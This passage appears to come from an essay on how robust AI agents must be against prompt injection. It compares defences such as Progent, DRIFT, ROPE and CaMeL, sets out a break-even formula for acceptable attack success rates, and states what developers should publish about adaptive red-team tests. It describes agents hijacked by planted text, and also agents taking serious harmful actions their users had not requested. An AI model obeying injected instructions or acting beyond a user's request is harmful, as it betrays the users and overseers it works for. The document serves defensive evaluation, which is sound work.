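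ROPE looks like the best compromise here, but several of its inventors also ran the test. It kept its advantage on AgentDyn, where an agent often has to change its plans. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of those tasks without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn, but they cite an earlier test in which it completed none of the tasks.

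The restrictions helped most where text filters were weakest. When a user asked the agent to do whatever a web page listed, attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past the PIGuard filter 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user spelled out the whole task. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE restricting the agent, at most 11% of attacks got through for any kind of request. On the vaguest requests, Progent and DRIFT often limited the agent to reading, which blocked legitimate actions as well as the attacker's.

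Damianakis and Psounis took successful injections that AutoPI had found against an undefended Qwen3.6-35B, one for each of 351 scenarios, and replayed them unchanged against the same model with each defence added. Of these injections, 7.7% still succeeded against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. These rates are a lower bound, because AutoPI had no chance to adapt to the defences. With the defences in place, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell by 18 to 32 percentage points.

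That loss is much larger than the few points lost with Progent and ROPE in the table, and other measurements also vary. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6% but reduced utility by 16.7 points. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that work through a command line, reports the least encouraging result. Adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL brought no measurable gain in security, and Progent removed 64% to 75% of the agent's usefulness on three of four models. The CaMeL version was only a simplified check on commands, so this doesn't refute the full design, but it does suggest that an agent with free use of a command line is very hard to restrict without removing most of its usefulness.

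### How robust does an agent have to be?

How much resistance the model itself needs depends on what these limits leave a hijacked agent able to do. Suppose an agent runs S sessions a year, a share e of them contain an injection, and a share p of those injections succeed. Here p counts only injections that the agent reads, unlike in the email campaign. The expected number of hijacks is S × e × p. If each costs L and the defender will tolerate an expected yearly loss of A, the highest acceptable success rate is

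p = A / (S × e × L)

All the inputs below are assumptions, chosen to show how the answer changes.

The first case is a company with 500 programmers, each of whom runs 1,000 coding sessions a year. If one session in 10,000 contains an injection, the company's agents encounter 50 a year. The second case is one person whose browser agent is logged in to a bank. If the agent runs 250 sessions a year and one session in 1,000 contains an injection, it encounters one injection every four years.

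| Deployment | Loss per hijack | Tolerable loss per year | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with publishing keys | $1 million | $10,000 | 0.02% |
| Coding agent with limited test keys | $1,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| Browser agent with full access to a bank account | $5,000 | $1 | 0.08% |
| Browser agent with a $100 limit set by the bank | $100 | $1 | 4% |

In Anthropic's stress test, the newer Shade attacker succeeded in 12.8% of attempts on coding agents built on Fable 5.1 with probes. At that rate, the company with publishing keys would suffer more than six hijacks a year and lose $6.4 million. With test keys, it would lose $6,400, which is within its limit. The company can replace the keys this afternoon, and doing so reduces its losses as much as making the model a thousand times harder to fool.

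These averages apply to ordinary attackers. An attacker who wants this particular company's keys may make 200 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have to be under about 0.005% to keep the chance of any success below 1%.

The bank customer's average loss of a dollar a year comes from a few people losing a lot. If a million people use the agent, a success rate of 0.08% means that 200 of them lose $5,000 each in a year. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on whether the bank refunds them. The acceptable success rate also falls as attacks become more common, and would be 0.008% if one session in 100 contained an injection.

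The third case is a mail assistant with a billion users who each have one session a week. If one session in 10,000 contains an injection, the assistant receives 100,000 injections a week, and if 0.05% of those succeed, there are 50 hijacks a week. The 0.05% is optimistic. OpenAI reported that rate for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, but its figure for indirect injections against the newer GPT-6 Sol implies a success rate of 2.87%.

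| Assumption changed | Hijacks per week |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One session in a million contains an injection | 0.5 |
| Each user has a session every day | 350 |
| 2.87% of injections succeed | 2,870 |
| One session in 100 contains an injection | 5,000 |
| Daily sessions, 2.87% success and one session in 100 | about 2 million |

Keeping the starting case to one hijack a week would require an attack success rate of 0.001%. A developer would need to see about 300,000 independent attacks fail in a row to show this with 95% confidence. Peters-Gill and colleagues found no successes in 949 cases with their multi-agent version of CaMeL, which rules out only rates above about 0.4%. For a product of this size, reasoning from the design about what planted text can reach is more useful than any test of feasible length.

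A low average success rate can also hide an injection that always works. Suppose one injection in 2,000 works every time and the others never do, which averages to 0.05%. An attacker who found that one and put it in all 100,000 sessions would hijack the assistants of 100,000 people in a week. The low average would not protect any of them, but limits on what the assistant can do would still hold.

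### What developers would have to publish

A claim that the risk is negligible needs evidence for each number in these calculations. Any attack success rate should be reported with the number of attempts allowed, what the attacker knew and which safeguards were in use.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is a fairly good example. Anthropic reports 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each, gives the software versions, and says that the testers had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, which was not part of the comparison. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, that rules out success rates above about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario tend to fail for the same reason, and even with no successes in 72 scenarios, up to 4% of scenarios could be vulnerable. The attackers also did not adapt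 to auto mode, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who do. Anthropic's published account does not give the cost per success for such an attacker.

That cost should include failed searches, the price of the attacking model and any monitoring the attacker has to evade. A developer should report it for the cheapest attack that works, and for the weakest scenarios as well as the average. Damianakis and Psounis add that evaluations should list the injection techniques they cover and give results for each class.

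Somebody other than the developer should run the adaptive tests against the complete product and be free to publish bad results. The testers also need attacks the developer has never seen. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research included such a set. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier using other attacks, the classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

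No laboratory test can measure how often agents encounter injections in ordinary use. In the mail example, changing that one assumption moved the result from one hijack every two weeks to 5,000 a week. Companies that run agents are in the best position to count injections, confirmed hijacks, losses and the time each fix took. They would also have to publish the number of sessions. Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety system flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested. Nobody can turn those percentages into a risk per user without knowing how many sessions the system flagged. The percentages also don't separate injections from the agent's own mistakes.

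Every such claim also needs an expiry date, because attackers improve while a released model stays the same, as the newer Shade showed with Sonnet 5. Suppose a successful attack costs ten times what it brings in, and better tools halve that cost every six months. The attack would break even in about 20 months. A sensible rule would require retesting at least twice a year, and immediately after any change to the model, its monitors or its permissions, or after anyone publishes an attack that breaks a similar product. If the cost per success has fallen below the attacker's likely gain, the developer should withdraw the claim and reduce what the agent can do until the model improves.
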